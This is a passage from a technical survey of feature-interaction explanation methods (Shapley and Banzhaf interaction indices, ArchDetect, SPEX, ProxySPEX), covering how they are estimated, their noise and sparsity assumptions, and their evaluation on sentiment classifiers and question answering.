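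For the 20-feature rule, all four indices dilute the jump of 2 across many pairs, but pairs outside the rule score exactly zero, so the rule's pairs still rank first. Dilution can affect the ranking when other interactions are present. For example, a pair with a mixed difference of 0.02 in every context scores 0.02 under every index, so it would rank above the rule's pairs under STII and Banzhaf, and below them under SII and Faith-Shap.

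### The synthetic test again

The exact values conflict with the AUCs that Tsang and colleagues reported for SII and STII on their synthetic functions. Functions F2 to F4 contain 20-feature rules. Exact indices would rank every pair in F2 and F3 correctly, but three of the four published AUCs for those two functions were close to chance. An exact computation would have taken 2^40 runs, about a trillion, so the AUCs must be based on estimated indices. Tsang and colleagues describe STII as using random feature orderings but don't say how many, though the number can be estimated from the AUCs.

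The two 20-feature rules of F2 overlap, and 335 of its 780 feature pairs interact. In a random ordering, an STII sample for a pair inside a rule is non-zero only if the rule's other 18 features come before both members. Only the last two features of each rule meet this condition, so one ordering gives non-zero samples for about two of the 335 pairs. The remaining interacting pairs tie at zero with the non-interacting ones, so the AUC is one half plus half the fraction of interacting pairs detected.

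F3 differs because its first rule requires features 1 to 20 to be *absent*. A pair's Δ is then 2 whenever none of the other 18 features is in the context, which happens if the first of the 20 to arrive belongs to the pair. In every ordering, Δ is nonzero for 19 of the rule's pairs. The exact STII of a pair in this rule is 0.2, 19 times its value for the rule that requires presence.

The expected AUCs for one ordering and for 20 orderings come close to the two sets of published figures:

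| Function | One ordering, expected | Preprint | 20 orderings, expected | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| F3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| F4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

This reconstruction does not prove how many orderings Tsang and colleagues used. But a sample of about 20 would account for all three final scores, including the odd 0.78, and a single ordering would account for the preprint's results.

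SII's scores of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 suggest a different kind of sampling from random orderings. Even one random ordering per pair, with the pair treated as a single feature, would find about one in 19 of the pairs in each rule and give an AUC of about 0.53 on F2. The scores fit an estimator that draws contexts with about half the features present. Such contexts almost never contain all 18 other features in a 20-feature rule, but they would easily reveal the three pairs in F4's three-feature rule, and finding only those three gives an AUC of 0.51.

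More samples would have raised the AUCs, but slowly. For STII, one ordering of n features gives one mixed difference for every pair and takes n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 runs, half of what ArchDetect needs. For 40 features that is 821 runs. With the same 1,642 runs as ArchDetect, STII gets two orderings and stays close to chance on F2. Getting a nonzero difference at least once for every pair in a single 20-feature rule takes about 1,100 orderings on average, or 900,000 runs. The low AUCs therefore reflect the estimates rather than the definitions of SII and STII, but anyone who uses these indices on a 40-feature input has to estimate them too.

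### Estimating the scores

Computing one interaction score exactly requires running the classifier on all 2^n versions of an input with n features, which is about a billion runs for 30 features. The same outputs are enough to compute every index for every pair. Larger inputs require sampling or some knowledge of the model.

Sampling orderings is the simplest approach, and Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest it for STII. In their own experiments, they instead selected the features with high single-feature attributions and applied the exact formula to that subset. This can miss strong interactions. Suppose "not" lowers the logit by 2 alone and raises it by 2 next to "bad". Its Shapley value is zero, so the selection step may drop it, although the pair's mixed difference is 4.

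Sampling orderings is also inefficient because each output is used in only a few mixed differences. SHAP-IQ rewrites an index as a weighted sum of outputs. In the score of i and j, the weight of v(T) depends only on the size of T and on whether T contains both features, one or neither. Any run of the classifier can then contribute to the estimate for every pair. SVARM-IQ (2024) builds on this by dividing the sets T into layers according to their size and which members of the pair they contain. It averages the outputs within each layer and combines the averages, which removes the noise caused by drawing too many sets from one layer.

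KernelSHAP-IQ, also from 2024, extends KernelSHAP, a popular regression method for estimating Shapley values. It fits a weighted linear model, with terms for single features and pairs, to the sampled outputs. With 40 features, the linear model has 821 coefficients, including the constant, so the fit needs at least 821 runs of the classifier. The open-source Python package shapiq implements these estimators, the indices above, and an exact algorithm for decision tree ensembles.

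Other recent methods use the structure of the model or input. Muschalik and colleagues' GraphSHAP-IQ computes exact scores for graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph receives information only from nodes within a few steps. If the network's final stage is linear, most groups of distant nodes have Möbius coefficients of zero, so the method can skip them. For a molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs instead of a billion. But the method requires knowing how the network is built, and Muschalik and colleagues find that with a deep final stage, interactions spread beyond these neighbourhoods.

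Heidari and Rabusseau's TN-SHAP-G uses only the black box's outputs and the graph that links the atoms. It evaluates its substitute model at a few values of t. For a pair, D(t) is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 2, so enough values determine the whole curve. Integrating the curve gives SII with no sampling error, though errors in the substitute remain. They report a cosine similarity above 0.99 with exact scores after as few as 50 runs, 10 to 100 times fewer than SHAP-IQ and GraphSVX (a sampling method for graphs) needed.

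That figure is for the Shapley values of single atoms. For pairs, the similarity was at most 0.88 in the earlier comparison of baselines. A cosine of 0.87 means that, even after the best rescaling, the root-mean-square error is about half the root-mean-square size of the scores. The strongest pairs may still stand out, but the order of the others probably isn't preserved.

Results can be better on tabular data. Oh trained models on synthetic functions with known interactions and measured precision, the share of top-ranked pairs that really interact. Dedicated interaction indices reached a precision of 0.91 to 0.95, against 0.86 to 0.91 for a method that compares inputs with one feature replaced or one feature kept. Some of the errors may come from the models, since a trained model can learn interactions that the original function doesn't have.

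### False positives from noise

A survey by Tsang and colleagues warns that testing every combination of features separately has a high chance of producing false positives. This warning applies to data with random error, which a trained classifier doesn't have, so a score of zero is a true zero if it is computed exactly. Estimating the score reintroduces random error, and how much that affects the results depends on the estimator.

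If a model's output is the sum of 40 features, each contributing +1 if kept and −1 if removed, no two features interact. An estimator that samples orderings gives exactly zero for every pair, because each sample combines four outputs that differ only in whether the two features are kept, so the additive parts cancel. The estimator can still miss real interactions, as in F2.

A SHAP-IQ-style estimate of the Banzhaf index for the same model uses independent random versions of the input. Each output is multiplied by +4 if the version contains both i and j or neither, and by −4 if it contains exactly one, and the results are averaged. The estimate is unbiased because the additive parts cancel on average. But the output has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3, so after 1,642 runs each score has a standard error of 4 × 6.3/√1642, or about 0.62. The largest of 780 such scores will typically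 be about 2 in absolute value, which puts that pair at the top of the ranking, far above the SII score of 0.105 for a real 20-feature rule.

Regression avoids this problem because its single-feature terms absorb the additive part, which would otherwise leak into the pairwise terms. In a real network, interactions among three or more features can still leak into the pairwise terms.

A ranking always has a top pair, even when no features interact, so the scores need to be compared with their sampling error. One can estimate their standard errors by computing the scores in several independent batches. With 780 pairs, a score needs to be about four standard errors from zero to keep the chance of any false positive near 5%. One can also compute the mixed differences of the top pairs directly in a few contexts. Each difference takes four model runs and has no sampling error, so a pair that is additive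 in every context tested probably ranked high because of noise. Neither check finds interacting pairs whose scores were wrongly estimated to be near zero.

### What a negative score can mean

Muschalik and colleagues interpret a positive mixed difference as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. In *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support*, Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues (2026) interpret interactions between symptoms of APDS, a rare immune disorder, the same way. Their model uses SIIs as its coefficients and includes no interactions beyond pairs. They say a positive coefficient for a pair means that the two symptoms together raise the probability of disease by more than the sum of their separate effects. Strictly speaking, this comparison holds on the logit scale, because the coefficients act on the logit.

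This reading of the sign also assumes that both features raise the output, so it fails for "bad" and "awful", which are largely redundant but have a mixed difference of +1.5. Interpreting the sign of an interaction therefore requires checking the signs of the separate effects first.

Even when the features push upwards, a negative score has several possible causes. These three invented pairs all have a mixed difference of −2:

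| Joint effect | Neither | Only i | Only j | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saturation | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Switching off | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With substitutes, either feature alone produces the full effect. With saturation, the output approaches a ceiling (here 4), so the second feature adds less than it would alone. In the last row, j has no effect alone but cancels the effect of i, as "not" might cancel "good". Removing j changes nothing in the first case, lowers the output by 1 in the second and raises it by 2 in the third.

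Oh's taxonomy, from August 2026, tells some of these apart by also using three effects for each feature: the effect of adding it to the baseline (A), the effect of removing it from the original input (B), and the effect of all the other features without it (C). It labels each feature *inactive*, *standalone*, *reversed*, *amplified*, *redundant* or *gated*. If a feature's effect keeps its sign but is weaker in context, the feature is redundant when C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of the lost effect. Otherwise it is gated, meaning that the context suppresses its effect without replacing it. The taxonomy ignores negligible differences.

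For feature i in the table, A, B and C are 2, 0 and 2 with substitutes, and 3, 1 and 3 with saturation. Oh's rules label i redundant in both cases, so the taxonomy does not distinguish substitutes from saturation. In the last row, A, B and C for i are 2, 0 and 0, so i is gated. Feature j in that row has A = 0 and B = −2, so it is amplified, meaning that its effect appears only in context. Each label describes the role of one feature, and the two features in an interacting pair can have different roles.

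On models trained on Oh's synthetic functions, the labels agreed with the generating logic in 95% of cases. The taxonomy also works with the indices in this section. When Oh computed the labels from Shapley interaction values and the attribution of the remaining features, overall accuracy was 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for the original version. In a model of medical insurance costs, the interaction part of smoking's effect changed sign at a body-mass index of 30, so the sign of a feature's interaction can differ between customers.

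An index can be negative when the interaction in the intact input is positive. In three-feature parity, STII is −4/3 for each pair, but the pair's mixed difference is +4 when the third feature is present, as in the original input. This difference takes only four runs to compute, so it makes sense to report it next to any signed index.

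## Finding larger groups and handling long inputs

The detectors described so far suit inputs of a few dozen features. A film review can have several hundred words, and a question to a language model may come with pages of text. The number of pairs grows with the square of the input length, and the number of triples with its cube:

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Runs for ArchDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
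| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 422 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 10,102 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 1,001,002 |

Explaining one prediction with a million runs takes 28 hours at a tenth of a second per run. Testing every triple in the same two contexts would add 332 million runs, which would take more than a year.

### Merging pairs or scoring groups

ArchDetect's merging step produces the same group for the chain x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ as for the three-way product x₁x₂x₃. Scoring the group directly with its Möbius coefficient distinguishes the two functions, because the coefficient is 0 for the chain and 1 for the product. Computing it takes eight runs of the classifier.

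Long inputs make these chains more likely. If the kept pairs fell at random among 1,000 features, one large merged group would begin to form at about 500 pairs, or 0.1% of all pairs. Real interactions are less scattered than random pairs, but a word like "not" that interacts with many others can join them all into one group with fewer pairs.

Direct scoring requires knowing which groups to score. Scoring one group of five features takes only 32 runs in a given context, but 1,000 features contain about 8 trillion such groups. Regression methods like Faith-Shap have the same problem because they fit a coefficient for every candidate group. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, tried several of these indices on text and could score groups of four only for inputs of up to 15 features, groups of three for up to 31, and pairs for up to 63. Their own algorithm, SPEX (short for Spectral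 Explainer), avoids listing the groups.

### The sparsity hypothesis

Any value function v can be written as a weighted sum with one term for each of the 2^n groups of features. SPEX assumes that nearly all the weights are close to zero and that the few large ones account for most of the variation in the output across all maskings. It also assumes that the large weights belong to small groups, usually of fewer than five features.

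For short inputs, researchers can check whether a few interactions account for a model's outputs by running the model on every masked version of the input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) ranks the interactions in language models by strength and finds that the top 3% to 5% reproduce the outputs on all masked inputs with very little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports highly sparse interactions. But in longer inputs, even a small percentage can be a very large number of groups. Among 10 features, 3% of the possible groups is about 30, while among 40 features it is about 33 billion.

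The evidence for long inputs is less direct. When Kang and colleagues explained answers about passages of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX used only 36 coefficients on average, which accounted for 55% of the variation in the output. But SPEX can only return a short list of interactions, so the remaining 45% might come from thousands of weak interactions or from a few strong ones that it missed.

The assumption that interactions are sparse can easily fail. If an investigator explains probabilities instead of logits, or if the network reacts to the number of blanks in its input, nearly every pair of words can interact slightly, and no small set of pairs dominates. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

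### Parity coefficients and AND coefficients

The weights depend on the terms in the sum. Möbius coefficients are weights on AND terms, where a group's term is 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. SPEX uses *Fourier coefficients*, which are weights on parity terms. A group's parity term is +1 if an even number of its members are present and −1 if an odd number are:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all groups T

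F(T) = average of (−1)^|S∩T| v(S) over all 2^n sets S

For the invented "not bad" example, with logits of 0 for neither word, −0.5 for "not", −2.0 for "bad" and +1.0 for both, the two sets of coefficients are:

| Group | Möbius (AND) | Fourier (parity) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | −0.375 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| "bad" | −2.0 | 0.125 |
| "not", "bad" | 3.5 | 0.875 |

The logit of the whole phrase can be recovered from either column. The Möbius coefficients sum to 0 − 0.5 − 2.0 + 3.5 = 1.0. With both words present, the parity terms of the single words are −1, so the Fourier sum is −0.375 + 0.625 − 0.125 + 0.875 = 1.0.

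The pair's Fourier coefficient is a quarter of its mixed difference of 3.5. In longer inputs, it is a quarter of the mixed difference averaged over all contexts. That average is the Banzhaf interaction index. The pair's Möbius coefficient uses only the mixed difference in the empty context.

That averaging makes Fourier coefficients resistant to noise. Suppose each output has an independent random error of typical size σ. The Möbius coefficient of a group of g features adds and subtracts 2^g outputs, so its error is 2^(g/2) σ, which is 2σ for a pair and 5.7σ for a group of five. Running other masks doesn't reduce this error, because the coefficient depends only on those 2^g outputs. A Fourier coefficient estimated from N random masks has an error of about σ/√N, which shrinks with every extra run.

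An earlier algorithm looked for sparse Möbius coefficients and should have been fast, but Kang and colleagues report that it fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. For a trained classifier, this noise is mostly the many small interactions that a sparse method ignores.

### How SPEX works

SPEX first chooses masks that make coefficients collide. If every mask keeps or removes words 1 and 2 together, their parity terms are equal in every run, and the outputs determine only the sum of their coefficients. To produce such collisions, SPEX draws b random sets of features and combines them in all 2^b possible ways, where combining two sets gives the features that belong to exactly one of them. With b = 8, this gives 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and each of the 2^n coefficients appears in exactly one of them.

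If only a few coefficients are large, most of them will be the only large one in their sum. With 80 large coefficients scattered at random over 256 sums, each has about a 73% chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX repeats the procedure with C = 3 independent draws, which raises the chance of this happening at least once to about 98%.

Such a sum gives the size of the coefficient but not the group it belongs to. To identify the group, SPEX reruns all 256 masks with the same set of features flipped in each, from kept to removed or from removed to kept. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of flipped features, so each flipped set gives one bit of information about the group. Identifying one group of five among 1,000 features takes at least 43 bits.

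Some bits will be wrong because small coefficients in the same sum can change the sign. Kang and colleagues therefore take the flipped sets from a *BCH code*, a type of error-correcting code. Decoding is guaranteed to succeed if the number of wrong bits plus the number of features in the group is at most t, a parameter of the code. With t = 5, this guarantee allows up to three wrong bits for a pair and none for a group of five. SPEX also tries correcting the least certain bits, which can make decoding succeed in some harder cases.

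After SPEX decodes a group, it checks that the masks would have put that group in the sum it was decoded from. A random wrong answer would pass this check about once in 256 times. SPEX then subtracts the group's coefficient from the sums that contain it in all three draws. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX decodes again and repeats the process until it finds nothing new.

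The coefficients it has found form a *surrogate*, a simple function that predicts the output for any mask without running the model. Formulas convert these coefficients into Möbius coefficients, Banzhaf scores or SII with no further model runs.

The number of runs is approximately

C × 2^b × t × log₂(n)

For 1,000 features this is 3 × 256 × 5 × 10, or about 38,000. The actual number is 43,008, because codes come in fixed sizes and the unflipped masks also count. That is about 4% of what ArchDetect needs, and it covers groups of up to five. SPEX is inefficient for short inputs. With 20 features it takes 21,504 runs, about 50 times as many as ArchDetect, and it needs fewer runs only above about 177 features. Setting b = 4 cuts the runs by a factor of 16 but leaves only 16 sums per draw, so many more coefficients collide.

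### Question answering

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using two collections of questions. In HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, each sentence is a feature. In DROP, where questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, each word is a feature. The output v measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer when part of the text is masked.

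Their main measure is *faithfulness*, the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate predicts correctly (R²), on 10,000 random masks per input. The table compares SPEX with the best method that scores features singly and the best interaction index that they could run:

| Data and number of features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best other interaction index | Coefficients SPEX kept |
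|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 79 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – | 57 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | 36 |

On inputs short enough for an exhaustive index to run, SPEX performs about as well, and sometimes slightly worse. But SPEX also works on longer inputs, including film reviews of up to 2,047 words. On these longer inputs it beats the single-feature methods, though by only 0.04 on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words.

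In a second test, they used each surrogate to choose the features whose removal should change the output most, then removed those features and ran the model. For inputs of 32 to 63 features, removing SPEX's choices changed the output more than removing any other method's, on both question sets. On longer inputs, SPEX again did better than the single-feature methods.

HotpotQA also includes human annotations of the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and computed the average share of their sentences that people had marked. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, which used groups of up to three, at every number of training masks. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was exactly the three marked sentences.

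The measure doesn't test for interaction as such, since the annotators marked a set of sentences without recording which ones belong together. A method that ranked two marked sentences separately, with no joint effect, would get full credit for both. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, makes a similar objection. The model might also have used different sentences from the ones the annotators marked.

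A case study on GPT-4o mini goes further by rewriting the text to test a group that SPEX found. The prompt was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, while replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that the words matter jointly, although a full test would also replace them in pairs and threes.

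### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation is still a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that when a group has a large Fourier coefficient, its subgroups usually do too.

AND rules give a simple reason to expect this. If the output is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, the Fourier coefficients of the empty group, the two single features and the pair all have size 1/4. An AND rule on any number of features also has coefficients of equal size on all its subgroups. Pure parity is the opposite case, with one large coefficient on the full group and none on its subgroups.

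To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues take the k largest coefficients, remove one member at a time from each group, and count how often the smaller group is also on the list. The rate was above 80% for film reviews and for images with captions. This rate is partly automatic, because the only subgroup of a single feature is the empty group, whose coefficient is the average output and usually large. In their example, the list contains the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The rate is 7/8, even though the list's only interaction, {1, 3}, is missing one of its two single-feature subgroups, {3}. A stricter count, which requires every subgroup to be on the list, fell as the list grew but still mostly supported the hierarchy hypothesis.

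ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. It then trains *gradient-boosted trees* to predict the outputs from the masks. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because a tree splits first on a feature that matters by itself and then on features that matter given the first. ProxySPEX converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

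For film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The budgets were 2 to 8 times n log₂(n), so 100 sentences took between 1,300 and 5,300 runs, compared with 31,488 at SPEX's standard settings. ProxySPEX was only about three times faster for reviews and five times faster for captioned images, because training the trees also takes time. On HotpotQA and DROP, removing the features that ProxySPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by a sparse linear model, while SPEX did not beat the linear model on the same budget.

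The trees fail when the hierarchy is missing. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random groups of five features, with no effects from smaller groups, and the trees predicted it poorly. No single feature changes the average output of such a function, so there is no basis for choosing the first split.

### Successors in 2026

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also train trees on masked outputs, but their method, ProxySHAP, computes the interaction scores directly from the trees. They say ProxySPEX can discard small but real interactions because it keeps only enough Fourier coefficients to account for 95% of the total squared weight. For one table with 85 columns, raising the share to 99.9% still discarded more than 48% of the coefficients and hardly improved the scores.

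ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them back. Thies and colleagues recommend this correction for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs far exceeds n^(k−1) for groups of size k. Otherwise the correction tends to add more noise than it removes.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, although KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes more accurate on pairs in tables of about 30 columns with many runs. The results are weaker evidence about long texts, because the film reviews had only 14 features. All the inputs with more than 1,000 features were tables, and the models explained were boosted trees, which a tree proxy can easily imitate.

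*Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a cheaper language model to narrow a long document to a small region, then explains the target model on that region. It scores features individually, but one could run ArchDetect on the region instead, which would take 2,552 runs of the target model for 50 features. However, the filter could discard a sentence that matters only in combination with another.

### Random masks and the original input

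SPEX and ProxySPEX learn from random masks, which in a long text almost always remove about half the words. The methods therefore estimate how features interact in texts far from the original.

A pair's Fourier coefficient can have the opposite sign from its interaction in the original text. In the earlier "not very good" example, the mixed difference of "very" and "good" is +1.0 without "not" and −0.5 with it. Their Fourier coefficient is a quarter of the average of these two values, 0.0625, so the words appear to reinforce each other, although they do the opposite in the full phrase. The surrogate can still give the right answer if it also contains the coefficient of all three words, which is 0.1875, because 4 × (0.0625 − 0.1875) = −0.5. In a long text, that requires finding every group that contains the pair and has a sizeable coefficient.

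A sparse Fourier surrogate can miss a large rule entirely. The effect of the earlier 20-feature rule, which ArchDetect finds easily, is spread over about a million Fourier coefficients of roughly 0.000002 each. The surrogate drops them all, and its faithfulness barely changes.

SPEX's removal test is closer to the original input because it starts from the full text and removes a few features. Checking a particular group directly takes little compute. One can keep the rest of the text intact and run the model on every combination of the group's members, which takes 16 runs for the four words in the trolley problem.

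## What the detectors found in sentiment classifiers

Most of the evidence about what interaction detectors find in real text comes from film reviews. Words such as "not" and "never" change the effect of nearby words, and people have rated many review sentences by hand, so researchers can compare explanations with those ratings.

### Groups in single sentences

In their 2020 BERT experiments, Tsang and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences in which people rated each sentence and the phrases inside it. They ran ArchDetect on randomly chosen test sentences with the underscore baseline, merged the top three pairs in each sentence into groups, and scored the groups with ArchAttribute.

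Many of the groups make sense to a reader. In "I regret to report that these ops are just not extreme enough", ArchDetect grouped "regret" with "not extreme enough", and the group has a strongly negative score. In a sentence calling a movie lousy, unwatchable and unlistenable, it grouped "lousy" with an "un" that appears several words later. Other groups are harder to interpret. In "it's a worse sign when you begin to envy her condition", one group is "when you begin to".

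Two other methods chose overlapping words in the "regret" sentence. Integrated Hessians paired "regret" with "not" and "not" with "extreme". An earlier method by Tsang, which fits substitute models to the classifier's outputs, grouped "regret", "just", "not", "extreme" and "enough". The agreement is unlikely to be accidental because the methods work so differently, but it covers only one sentence.

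### Agreement with human ratings

Tsang and colleagues also measured how well each method's scores correlate with the human ratings of words and phrases:

| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Sampling Occlusion | 0.670 | 0.794 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.737 |
| Difference | 0.333 | 0.639 |
| STII | 0.657 | 0.286 |
| SII | 0.160 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 |

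Sampling Occlusion works only on unbroken stretches of text. Integrated Gradients sums the gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Difference is the drop in output when the phrase is removed from the full sentence.

These correlations test attribution rather than detection, because SST supplies the phrases. ArchAttribute runs BERT on each phrase alone, so its correlation of 0.836 largely measures how well BERT classifies fragments of reviews. One would expect a high value from a good sentiment classifier.

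The phrase column also compares different sets of phrases. Methods that could not handle groups of arbitrary size, such as the pairwise indices, were evaluated only on pairs, while ArchAttribute's figure also covers longer phrases. Each figure uses only the top and bottom tenth of that method's own scores, which raises the correlation. If scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.65 over all phrases would become about 0.84 in the two tails. Tsang and colleagues report similar results when they keep more of the scores.

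STII's score of 0.657 in the word column is inconsistent with exact calculation. For a single word, SII is by definition the Shapley value. STII is also the Shapley value if it scores only single words, but if it also scores pairs, it is v(i) − v(∅), which equals ArchAttribute. Calculated exactly, STII would therefore match either SII's 0.160 or ArchAttribute's 0.745. The most likely explanation is that the indices were scored from rough estimates, as in the synthetic test, and that SII's estimate was mostly noise. If so, the low SII figures are weak evidence about the index itself.

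In the preprint, Tsang and colleagues tested word scores by comparing them with the coefficients of a linear model that predicts sentiment from the words in a sentence, ignoring their order. On this test, ArchAttribute scored 0.809 and STII 0.754. One reviewer saw no reason to treat such coefficients as a reference, and the final version uses human ratings instead. All eight methods with word scores ranked in the same order on both tests.

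### The dispute over human ratings

The same reviewer of the paper by Tsang and colleagues also objected that a classifier may make its prediction for different reasons than a person would, so a low correlation with human ratings doesn't mean the explanation is unfaithful. Another reviewer saw no evidence that agreement with the ratings makes an explanation more interpretable, and suggested a study with human participants.

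Tsang and colleagues replied that they were measuring *coherence*, the consistency of an explanation with what people already believe, and had not claimed to measure faithfulness. They argued that coherence matters because a user who sees an implausible explanation may conclude that a working model has failed. They also cited an earlier experiment in which explanations that agreed with human ratings increased people's trust in a model. The final version of the paper explicitly states that the aim is to measure coherence.

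The reply explains what the numbers mean, but it concedes the reviewer's main point. Greater trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. Suppose a classifier has wrongly learned to treat the word "documentary" as praise. A faithful method would give the word a positive score, but human raters would call it neutral, so the method's agreement score would fall because it revealed the mistake. High agreement with human raters is mild evidence of faithfulness when the classifier mostly agrees with people, but it is no evidence about the cases where the classifier disagrees with them.

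Human ratings also can't show which detector finds the best groups. SST has ratings only for phrases within a sentence's grammatical structure, so it has none for a group such as "lousy … un". This may be partly why Tsang and colleagues used only pictures to compare ArchAttribute's results across detectors. The completeness check could compare the detectors without human ratings if their groups were of similar size.

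### Predicting the output on masked reviews

A later line of work avoids human judgement and checks whether an explanation predicts the classifier's own behaviour. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, eight from SST and the rest longer reviews from the website IMDb. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the output was the logit of the positive class. Each word was a feature, and a token that stands for an unknown word replaced the removed ones. The measure was again R² on random masks:

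| Words in the review | SPEX | Single words only (Banzhaf values) | Words and pairs (Faith-Banzhaf) | Coefficients SPEX kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 370 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 209 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 150 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – | 118 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | 114 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | 100 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | – | 86 |
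| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |

The scores in the Banzhaf column are close to the best any additive explanation can achieve on these masks, so they estimate how much of the classifier's behaviour is additive. In reviews of 32 to 63 words, single words account for about two thirds of the variation, pairs add roughly another fifth, and larger groups add very little. DistilBERT's sentiment score is therefore mostly a sum of individual word effects, with a substantial correction for pairs, at least when about half the words are missing.

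For the longest reviews, SPEX explains 12 percentage points more than single words do and leaves 29 percentage points unexplained. The sparsity assumption also looks weaker on the shortest reviews, where SPEX kept an average of 37% of all possible coefficients to reach its perfect score.

Shapley values did badly on this test. Their R² was 0.62 on the shortest reviews, but from 32 words upwards it was negative, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Kang and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to divide up the output on the original text, and the test uses random masks. The result is a reason not to use Shapley values to predict masked outputs, but a method that predicts poorly can still rank pairs sensibly.

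When Kang and colleagues removed the most influential words from reviews, SPEX did about as well as the pairwise indices where those could run, and better than single-word methods on longer texts.

Butler and colleagues repeated this removal test on 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words, with 8n log₂(n) runs for each method. Both ProxySPEX and SPEX beat a sparse linear model. The researchers also found that almost every strong interaction could be built up one word at a time, with each intermediate group also among the strongest. Searching for pairs only among the words with high single scores is therefore less risky.

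### "Never fails"

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show the value of interactions. Masking "never" changes the classifier's score from positive to negative. Single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX groups the two words, which form a double negative.

The single-word scores are correct. Suppose the logit is 3 for the full sentence, −2 without "never", −1 without "fails" and 1 without either. Removing "never" lowers the logit by 5 and removing "fails" lowers it by 4, so each word does support the positive prediction in this sentence. But removing both lowers it by only 2. The mixed difference of 7 measures the dependence between the two words. A reader who saw only the single-word scores might conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as a positive word.

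A comparison of single-word methods provides indirect evidence of interactions in a newer model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five explanation methods on 100 inputs to a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. LIME, KernelSHAP and a third method that fits scores to many masked inputs all beat leaving out one word at a time. If the model were additive, leaving out one word would give the same scores as the fitted methods, apart from estimation error, so their consistent lead suggests that the words interact. The lead appeared in log-odds as well as in probabilities, so the conversion from logits to probabilities can't be the only cause.

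The study clipped probabilities at 0.0001 (log-odds of about −9.2) before converting them to log-odds. Masking unimportant words sometimes pushed the probability close to that limit. A single output like that could outweigh the other three in a mixed difference, so checking for clipped values is worthwhile before trusting a high-ranking pair.

### Tests on rewritten texts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation must predict the effects of a set of changes to the input, and the model's training must have included or prepared it for inputs changed in that way. With its high R² on masked short reviews, SPEX meets the first condition much more clearly than the second, because a classifier trained on complete reviews has had little preparation for reviews in which half the words are unknown.

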